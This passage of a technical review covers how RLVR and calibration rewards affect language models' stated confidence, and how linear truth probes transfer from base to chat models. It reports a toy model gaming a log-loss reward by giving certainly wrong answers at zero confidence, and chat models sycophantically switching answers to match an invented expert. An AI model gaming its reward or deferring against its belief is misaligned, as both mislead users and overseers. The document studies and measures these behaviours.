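Two other papers include a plain correctness reward as a baseline. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the released Qwen3-8B on math. Each table cell gives the figure before and after RLVR.

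| Tests | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| The same model, six other sets | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues, math | 0.593 → 0.642 | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| The same model, eight other sets | 0.454 → 0.439 | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, math, stated confidence | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
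| The same model, math, token probability | 0.490 → 0.604 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.80 → 0.85 |

The last column rises by 0.02 to 0.07 in every row. ECE falls on the kind of problem used in training because accuracy rises by more than this. ECE rises on other questions, where accuracy hardly changes or drops. The same RLVR training run can therefore appear to improve calibration or to cause overconfidence, depending on the test questions.

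After training, the model's HotpotQA figures match those of a model that always claims complete certainty. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the same tendency to claim 85% to 100% confidence looked like good calibration because accuracy was about 90%.

Part of the increase in ECE on the six other sets comes from a difference in prompts. Damani and colleagues asked the base model to analyze its confidence, but took the trained model's confidence from a sentence added after its answer. When they prompted the trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE on those sets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. When they repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, RLVR changed ECE on the other sets by 0.01 or less. These results weaken the evidence that RLVR harms calibration on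 unfamiliar questions, but none of them shows an improvement.

### Why a correctness reward sharpens answers

Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. A model maximizes its expected correctness reward by always answering A, but it minimizes its expected log loss by giving A with probability 0.7. Let q be the model's probability of A, written as the logistic function of a single trainable number s. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4q, and its slope with respect to s is 0.4 · q(1 − q). This slope is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so increasing the reward always means raising q. The expected log loss on the right answer has slope q − 0.7 with respect to s, so reducing it moves q toward 0.7 from either side.

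| Probability of A (q) | Push from the correctness reward | Push from log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.100 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | +0.084 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.036 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | +0.004 | −0.29 |

The correctness reward keeps increasing q past 0.7. Its effect weakens as q approaches 1 but never reverses, so a short training run may stop well before complete certainty. A KL penalty would limit the increase, but Damani and colleagues trained without one, as many recent recipes do.

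A model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward as one that puts it all on a single correct response. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* is therefore not quite right in its stronger claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on one. Overconfidence arises when the model can't distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones and the reward still favors committing to one, not when the model is certain of a correct response.

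This derivation concerns the probabilities of answers. A correctness reward does not directly train the confidence that a model states in words, so any change in stated confidence is a side effect. The two measures can end up quite different. After RLVR on HotpotQA, the answer tokens in Damani and colleagues' model had an average probability close to 1, with an ECE of 0.36, but small differences in that probability still separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. In the version trained on math, answer probability was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

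Sharpening can also damage the ranking of answers by confidence, which adjusting the temperature can't repair. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, tracked models through GRPO training, using the average log probability of a response's tokens as its confidence. They paired right and wrong responses to the same question. As accuracy rose, the share of pairs in which the right response had the higher confidence steadily fell.

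The proposed explanation is that GRPO increases the average gap in log probability between right and wrong responses, which does not ensure that right responses rank above wrong ones. For example, three pairs with gaps of +10, −1 and −1 have a total gap of 8, but only one pair is in the right order. Three pairs with gaps of +1 are all in the right order, but their total is only 3. An objective that rewards the total would score the first case higher. This argument shows only that GRPO does not guarantee a good ranking; the evidence that ranking actually declines is experimental. The proposed replacement, CAPO, uses a logistic function that gives most weight to pairs in the wrong order. It improved ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy as good as GRPO's or better.

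### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues address the missing signal about stated confidence with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model whose answer has probability p of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. That reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.7, stating q = 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, and stating q = 1 gives 0.40.

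Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but using it in place of the Brier score can give a model a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt. With log loss, an honest report has an expected reward of p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 0.65. A model can instead get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues produced this behavior in a toy task in which the model had to predict a random draw. The version trained with log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. The version trained with the Brier score kept attempting the task and reached 34% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version did not do this, and its results were only slightly worse than RLCR's.

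The table compares the methods after training on HotpotQA. The classifier is a second language model, fine-tuned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
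| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement came from correcting the average level of confidence. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.621, equal to the accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is less than half of RLVR's but still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on math instead, RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on math and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR.

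Most of the gain comes from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The written reasoning that Yoon and colleagues found beneficial was lengthy reasoning about the question itself, and they too found that a separate passage about confidence helped only a little.

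Damani and colleagues also made uncertainty unusually easy to see in the training data. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third, so the model could learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. They marked an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference text. RLCR therefore trains the model to estimate how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key contains a popular error, the model can earn the full reward by stating that error with complete confidence. The test sets were not designed around misconceptions, so good calibration on them doesn't show whether the model would be confident in a truth that most people reject.

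### Whether calibration costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that a combined reward such as RLCR's produces conflicting gradients for accuracy and calibration. Its proof concerns an overconfident model whose right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A training step toward higher accuracy makes right responses more common, which also raises average confidence. A step toward better calibration must lower average confidence.

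The proof's conclusion depends on holding fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match. Suppose a model gives its right responses a confidence of 0.95 and its wrong ones 0.85, and is right 40% of the time. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high. If training raises accuracy to 50%, average confidence rises to 0.90, but the gap shrinks to 0.40, so calibration improves too. In general, if the confidence attached to each response stays the same, average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. The proof therefore shows a conflict for a step that aims at the old accuracy, not a general conflict between calibration and accuracy. This is compatible with the theorem about RLCR, which describes the best possible model rather than the path that training takes.

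Experiments disagree about whether combining the correctness and calibration rewards lowers accuracy in practice. On the 2024 AIME, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports 40.0% accuracy for GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence, against 32.8% for RLCR. The difference is much smaller over all five math tests, at 57.4% against 56.5%. Wang and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B on math, found slightly higher accuracy with RLCR than with RLVR (65.3% against 64.2%). Combining the two rewards evidently does not necessarily lower accuracy.

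*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes an alternative, DCPO, which rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. The target for confidence is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the share of correct responses in the group sampled for the same question. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target. Across the five math tests, DCPO had an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 0.372 and 57.4% for GRPO with stated confidence.

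However, absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. With equal weights and a group that is 70% right, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish them minimizes its expected error by always outputting 0.85, when it should output 0.7. The good results suggest that this bias was small in practice, or that the model could often distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones.

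### Sampled confidence after written reasoning

Repeated sampling can make a reasoning model look underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models that wrote out their reasoning on math problems, although the same models were well calibrated when they answered immediately. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K's grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

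Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 make scattered mistakes, so the most common answer has a confidence of 0.6. If most problems in a set follow this pattern, the most common answer is right almost every time, and a confidence of 0.6 is far too low. But a randomly chosen solution would be right about 60% of the time. The model looks underconfident because the method takes a vote among the samples, which is more reliable than a single solution.

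RLVR should help in this case. If it raises the share of right solutions from 30 to 48 out of 50, the vote's confidence rises to 0.96, close to its actual accuracy. On hard problems where the most common answer is often wrong, the same sharpening would produce overconfidence. This could explain the difference between the two sets in the instruct models, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not isolate the effect of RLVR, and their instruct models had also gone through other later training.

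A comparison of a base model with a reasoning-trained one should therefore include the base model both with and without written reasoning. The base model starts out underconfident when it writes out its reasoning, so if only that condition is included, an increase in confidence may count as an improvement. Using only direct answers from the base model would confound the effect of reasoning with the effect of training.

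### Confidence stuck at a few values

By late 2026, researchers had several rewards that lower calibration error and had turned to studying how little stated confidence varies. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effective number of different confidence values that models use in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. A model that says 0.90 half the time and 0.95 the other half has an effective number of two. The number stayed below ten after training with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO, so many right and wrong answers had exactly the same confidence. These ties limit AUROC even when average calibration is good.

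Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning. When Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answered math problems, fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even among wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states. If a model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses, training will rarely sample 0.4, even when 0.4 would receive a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model states it.

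As a result, confidence falls much less than accuracy on harder problems. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of asking the model to write a number. The confidence score is the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the total for both, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. This resembles P(True), except that training adjusts the score directly through the squared error. They report that their method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on math and code.

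Wang and colleagues still have the model write its confidence as a number, but add a round of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 35 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 0.85 for those and 0.35 for the rest. They choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. They train the model on the confidence targets for all the selected responses, but on the reasoning only from the right ones.

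| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math ECE | Math AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On math, combining CalibSFT with RLCR greatly improved both calibration and ranking. On the eight other sets, which mostly ask for facts, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC. The model became less confident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713, only slightly above the 0.694 from RLCR alone. So far, training on checked math problems has reduced overconfidence on factual questions more than it has improved how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

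## Fitting a truth probe and moving it from a base model to its chat version

Calibration is a property of a model's outputs, while a truth probe works on its hidden states. Researchers can use a probe to check whether a base model's separation between true and false statements remains after developers turn it into a chat assistant. The simplest probe for this is the mass-mean probe (Marks and Tegmark, 2023).

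### The difference of means

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false and otherwise alike, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France".
2. Run each statement through the base model and record the hidden state h at one layer and one token.
3. Average the hidden states of the true statements, and subtract the average for the false ones.
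4. Test the resulting direction on topics that played no part in computing it.
5. Apply the same direction, unchanged, to the hidden states of the later model.

The third step gives the truth direction t:

t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The probe's output is σ(h·t), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose two true statements have hidden states (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so their difference t is (3, −1). The true statements score 11 and 15, and the false ones score 1 and 5. All four scores are positive, so the probe would label every statement true. Researchers usually set the dividing line between true and false by first subtracting the average hidden state from each h. Here that lowers every score by 8, and the probe labels all four statements correctly.

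The dividing line matters when we apply the probe to another model. If later training adds (2, 0) to every hidden state, all four scores rise by 6. The higher-scoring false statement now crosses the line, so accuracy falls to 75%. AUROC is still 1 because every true statement still scores above every false one. A frozen probe can therefore lose accuracy even if the truth direction hasn't changed. Comparing it with a probe refitted on the later model helps identify what changed.

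| Frozen base probe on the later model | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The base direction still works |
| Low accuracy, high AUROC | High accuracy | The hidden states shifted, but the direction still works |
| Low AUROC | High AUROC | The information is still there, but along another direction |
| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | A linear probe can no longer find the information at that layer and token |

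### Choosing the layer and the token

Most studies read the hidden state at the last token of the statement. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing to choose a layer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ran a true statement and a false one, then ran the false one again with a single hidden state copied from the true run. If the copy shifts the model's answer from FALSE toward TRUE, the answer depends on information at that layer and token. The copies that shifted the answer were at the city, the country and the last token, in nearly the same layers before and after post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the probe at layer 12 of 32.

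A probe can score almost perfectly at a layer and still track something other than truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe detected whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on negated statements too.

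At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. Du and colleagues also used layer 12, so their direction may mix the two. Their probe tests would not have revealed this, because they left out the negated datasets used for causal tracing.

Testing on unseen topics also has limits. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple city statements did much worse on sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but training on the shorter ones did not find the right direction for reading it.

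### The base probe on later models

Du and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two models trained from it, Meta's Instruct model and the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. Neither of these was trained from the other, so the difference between them isn't the effect of adding preference training to the SFT model. For each of six datasets, they computed the truth direction from the other five and measured its accuracy on that dataset.

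| Accuracy (%) | Base model, base probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
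| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

Moving the probe from the base model to the Instruct model reduces accuracy very little on these topics. On the Instruct model, the frozen base probe averages 93.2% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a probe fitted on the Instruct model itself. The base probe's largest loss is 2.3 points on the animal statements, which is about four of the 164 statements.

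The base probe also works better on the Instruct model than on the base model it was fitted to, mostly because its accuracy on the city statements rises from 81% to 96%. The probe's direction is the same, so the change must be in the hidden states. Either the true and false statements lie further apart along that direction, or the dividing line falls in a better place between them. Accuracy can't show which, but AUROC could.

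The results for Mistral 7B and its instruct version are similar, with the base probe ahead by up to 4.7 points and never behind by more than 0.2. Du and colleagues also tried a Mistral SFT model but dropped it because its performance on these datasets was no better than guessing. If they mean the probe's accuracy, this is the only one of the four cases where the later model may have lost the separation, and the published conclusion that later training preserves the separation doesn't cover that case.

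### Steering with the base direction

To test whether a model uses the direction, Du and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the model judged a statement, or subtracted it, and measured how far the answer moved. For a false statement, the effect is

(D after − D before) / (1 − D before)

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If D goes from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. An effect of 1 means that the model has become certain of the opposite answer.

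On the Instruct model, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 across the six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the model's own direction. For example, the Instruct model classified "The city of Paris is in China" as false with certainty, but after steering with either direction, it gave TRUE a probability of 0.94. This is good evidence that both models use something along this direction to classify simple statements, although it could represent the model's answer rather than the statement's truth.

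### Refusal directions and entropy neurons

Two models with the same pretraining might share almost any direction, so for comparison Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the Llama Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

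The contrast is less clear in other models. The base direction made the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. In the small Qwen 1.5 chat model, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction, which cut them to 4%.

The refusal experiment also compared the models under different conditions. The later models used their official chat templates while the base models used an improvised one, and the Llama directions came from different token positions in the base, SFT and Instruct models. Some of the difference between the refusal directions may therefore come from the prompts. Still, the experiment shows that the method can detect a difference between checkpoints.

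Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the change in confidence that often follows later training. They examined entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that make all the output probabilities more or less extreme while leaving their order nearly unchanged, much like a temperature setting. If later training had altered these neurons, that could explain why chat models are overconfident. Of the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model, the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared eight, and the base and SFT versions shared all ten. The shared neurons also had nearly the same output weights.

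They conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but they compared only the neurons' output weights. A neuron with unchanged output weights can still have a larger effect if earlier layers activate it more strongly, so the result rules out only one way entropy neurons could cause the difference.

### Whether the probe reads the coming answer

Du and colleagues describe their probe's input in two ways. According to the main text, each statement comes after four labeled examples and is followed by "This statement is:", and the probe reads the last token. According to the appendix, the probe reads the statement alone, and only the steering tests use the longer prompt.

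If the main text is right, the probe reads the token just before the model outputs TRUE or FALSE. The hidden state there must carry information about the next word, so the probe may be detecting the model's upcoming answer. On simple facts that answer is nearly always correct, so a probe for the answer would score as well as a probe for truth. The steering results would also be less surprising, because steering with a direction that represents the word TRUE should make the model more likely to output it. If the appendix is right, this objection is much weaker, because the model was not about to answer when the researchers recorded its hidden states, yet the direction they found still changed its later answers.

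Poulis and colleagues tested how much such a prompt matters. They fitted one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements with a request to judge them, which began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the two probe directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to 0. Differently worded requests gave very similar directions. The results held when the researchers replaced the final colon with a period, so the difference doesn't come from the punctuation mark that the probe reads.

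Asking the model for a judgment also changed how well probes transferred between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to city statements when the model only read them, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgment. This could be because a shared "yes" or "correct" signal appears whenever the model is about to give a verdict, or because the request made the model compute correctness in the same way for both tasks.

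These results partly support the objection, because a probe fitted just before a verdict can have a very different direction from one fitted on a bare statement. But the bare-statement probes often still worked when Poulis and colleagues applied them to prompts with the request. For the simplest city statements, performance dropped sharply only at particular layers. Since one probe can often work in the other's setting even when their directions are almost at right angles, the angle must be a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. The experiment used only finished chat models, so it doesn't show whether the effect of the request changes with training.

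### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension of the hidden state equally, even those that hardly vary. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state has a standard deviation of 10 across the test statements, the second has one of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. A probe with weights (1, 5) and one with weights (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the first entry accounts for almost all the variation in both probes' scores, so they rank the statements almost identically.

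Cosine similarity can also overstate how much two probes agree. Weights of (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the two probes rank the same statements in nearly opposite orders.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, replace the ordinary measure with one that takes account of this variation:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

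Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which describes how much each entry of the hidden state varies and how the entries vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, which is 0.995 for the first toy pair and −0.98 for the second.

In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on another. The new similarity measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This close fit is partly expected, because if one probe separates the test statements well, another probe whose scores correlate with it usually will too. The measure also depends on the test data, so two probes can be similar on statements about cities but dissimilar on other statements.

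Du and colleagues report high ordinary cosine similarity between the truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct models. This similarity alone would be weak evidence that the models share a truth direction. The frozen probe's accuracy is much better evidence, because it shows that the base direction classifies the later model's statements correctly.

### Sycophantic answers in base and chat models

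Ying and colleagues found a case in which later training does make a difference. They asked a model science and mathematics questions from MMLU to get its original answers, then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert who favored one of the answers. In the sycophantic cases, the expert favored a different answer and the model switched to it. In the matching honest cases, the expert favored the model's original answer and the model kept it.

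The researchers trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical statements and facts about fictional worlds, then tested them on these pairs. In Llama 70B, AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat version. In Llama 8B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. The researchers fitted new probes for each model, so these results don't show how well a frozen base probe would work on the chat version.

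The chat model still had the information. A probe trained directly on sycophantic and honest answers in Llama 70B's chat version had an AUROC above 0.95, and one trained on all the kinds of data together also did well. The probes trained on plain statements were using a direction that largely missed it. (They also failed when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest speaker.)

Both papers can be right because they measure different things. Du and colleagues tested whether the direction for simple facts moves during later training, while Ying and colleagues tested whether sycophantic answers differ from honest ones along that kind of direction. Suppose that in both models, true and false facts differ only in the first entry of the hidden state. In the base model, a sycophantic answer is lower than an honest one by 1 in the first entry and 1 in the second. In the chat model, it is lower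 by 0.3 in the first and 2 in the second. The factual direction hasn't moved, so a frozen factual probe still works perfectly on facts. But it separates sycophantic from honest answers less well in the chat model, because most of the difference is now in the second entry, which the probe doesn't use.

A direct test of this explanation would be to fit a factual probe on the base model and apply it, without refitting, to the chat model's sycophantic answers. Neither paper reports this experiment.

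The model agrees with the user in both the sycophantic and the honest cases, so a probe that tracked only agreement would have an AUROC of 0.5. The chat models' scores are closer to 0.5 than the base models' are. But a truth probe could also do badly because a letter chosen for a hard science question is so unlike the simple statements the probe was trained on, and 0.74 is weak even for the base models.

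It is also uncertain whether the switched answers are lies. Ying and colleagues treat the original answer as the model's belief, but an unsure model might reasonably defer to a physics professor. Llama 70B's chat version switched its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when its original answer had low confidence. To check for this, the researchers kept only the cases with a confident original answer, or only those with a correct one, and got similar results.

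In the two Qwen pairs, the effect appeared only with stronger regularization, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small. The result is therefore less general than the Llama figures alone suggest, since fitting a probe with different settings can produce different directions from the same hidden states.

### Probe error on OLMo 3

Wu and Wei (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026) found that truth probes work better on models trained beyond the base stage. Their dataset has about a million short statements in matched pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They fitted new linear probes on the OLMo 3 base models and on later checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter chat line and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning line. They report probe error as 1 minus AUROC.

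| OLMo 3 model | Labels used to fit the probe | Error, base model | Error, later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of each model had errors within 0.002 of one another, so nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. Error fell by about a quarter to a third with 1,000 labels, but by only about 14% with a million. The improvement from post-training therefore seems to come more from making the information easier to find than from adding to it.

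The format of the inputs could explain part of this. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's message in a chat template, even to the base models, and read a template token after the statement, just before the model's reply would begin. SFT trains a model to start its reply at that point, so the hidden state there has to contain the information needed for the reply. A base model has had much less training on the template and may leave more of the information at earlier tokens, where this probe can't read it. This explanation fits the results well, since the improvement appears with SFT and is largest with few labels.

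Another of their experiments shows that the choice of token can have effects of this size. In three Qwen2.5 base models, a probe that combined the last 64 positions had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower than the last-token probe when both used 10,000 labels. In the largest of these models, the advantage shrank to 0.008 with a million labels. Later training lowered the error of OLMo 3 by 0.010 to 0.015, also with a million labels. The models differ, so the figures can't be subtracted from one another, but a change in which token positions hold the information could account for much of OLMo 3's gain.

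The chat format probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. Du and colleagues also found better separation between true and false statements after later training. When each Llama model had its own probe, average accuracy rose from 89.5% in the base model to 92.7% in the Instruct model. If their appendix is right, those probes used statements without a chat template. Probing the last token of the bare statement in each OLMo 3 checkpoint would show how much of the improvement depends on the chat format.

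Wu and Wei fitted a new probe for each checkpoint, so their results also don't show that the truth direction stayed the same. A refitted probe can improve even if later training moved the information to a completely different direction.

### When a frozen probe drifts

Further training on false material can make a frozen probe much less accurate. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to ordinary factual statements in finished chat models, then trained the models on invented documents that described a false version of the world. After this training, they applied the same probes to statements about whether various people, companies and objects exist.

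| AUROC of the frozen probe, real against fictional | Original chat model | Trained directly on the documents | Update learned on the base model, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last column shows grafting, the method Nutter and colleagues propose. They trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. This roughly halved the loss in AUROC in Qwen, while in Llama the probe barely changed with either method. The results differed even though the documents and the training procedure were of the same kind, so researchers can't use a result for one model to predict how long a probe will remain reliable in another.

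The drop in Qwen has two possible explanations. The truth direction may have moved, so that the old probe no longer matched it. Or the probe may still have worked and registered a real change in what the model treated as true, in which case its lower score against the answer key would reflect the model's new errors. Qwen's answers did change. After direct training, it gave a 53% probability that Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3%.

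Direct training also changed Llama's answers a great deal. The probability it gave that an entity was real averaged 86.5 percentage points higher for real entities than for fictional ones before the training, and 50.3 points higher afterwards. The frozen probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02. Both results can hold, because the gap between two averages can shrink while most real entities still rank above most fictional ones.

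Refitting the probe on ordinary facts after the training would help distinguish the two explanations for Qwen. If the new probe ranks real entities above fictional ones as accurately as the old probe did before the training, the direction probably moved. If the new probe also gives the fictional entities high scores, the model's representation of them probably changed.

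## Following probes through reinforcement learning on checked answers

RLVR checks only the final answer, so the hidden states can change in any way that raises the reward. A truth probe fitted to an earlier checkpoint and then frozen may therefore stop working even if the model still represents the truth. Because the frozen probe can fail either when the direction has moved or when the information is lost, researchers also need to refit a probe on the later checkpoint to tell these cases apart. The refitted probe alone would not show whether the direction had moved.

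### Information that stays while its direction turns

Suppose that before RLVR, two true statements have hidden states (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two false ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference of means is (4, 0), so the probe uses only the first entry and separates the statements perfectly. Training then rotates every hidden state 90 degrees counterclockwise, which moves the true statements to (−1, 2) and (1, 2) and the false ones to (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The first entries are now −1 and 1 for both kinds of statement, so the frozen probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. Refitting the probe gives the direction (0, 4), which separates the statements perfectly again.

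If training had instead removed the difference between true and false statements, each kind would appear at both (0, 1) and (0, −1), and both probes would fail. The model might still represent truth at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If both probes work, training has preserved the old direction.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* gives some reason to expect the direction a truth probe uses to change during RLVR, though the paper did not test truth probes. It measures how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use. Two dimensions that vary equally count as 2, while two that split the variation 90 to 10 count as about 1.4. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, SFT and DPO spread the variation over more dimensions, and RLVR concentrated it in fewer.

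No published study appears to have followed a frozen factual truth probe through RLVR in a large model. The closest is Wu and Wei's work on OLMo 3, which used refitted probes. The probes' error hardly changed between DPO and RLVR, but because they were refitted, the truth direction could have changed. The other evidence comes from arithmetic mistakes, facts stated in the prompt, logic puzzles and the model's own answers.

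### Planted mistakes in a small model

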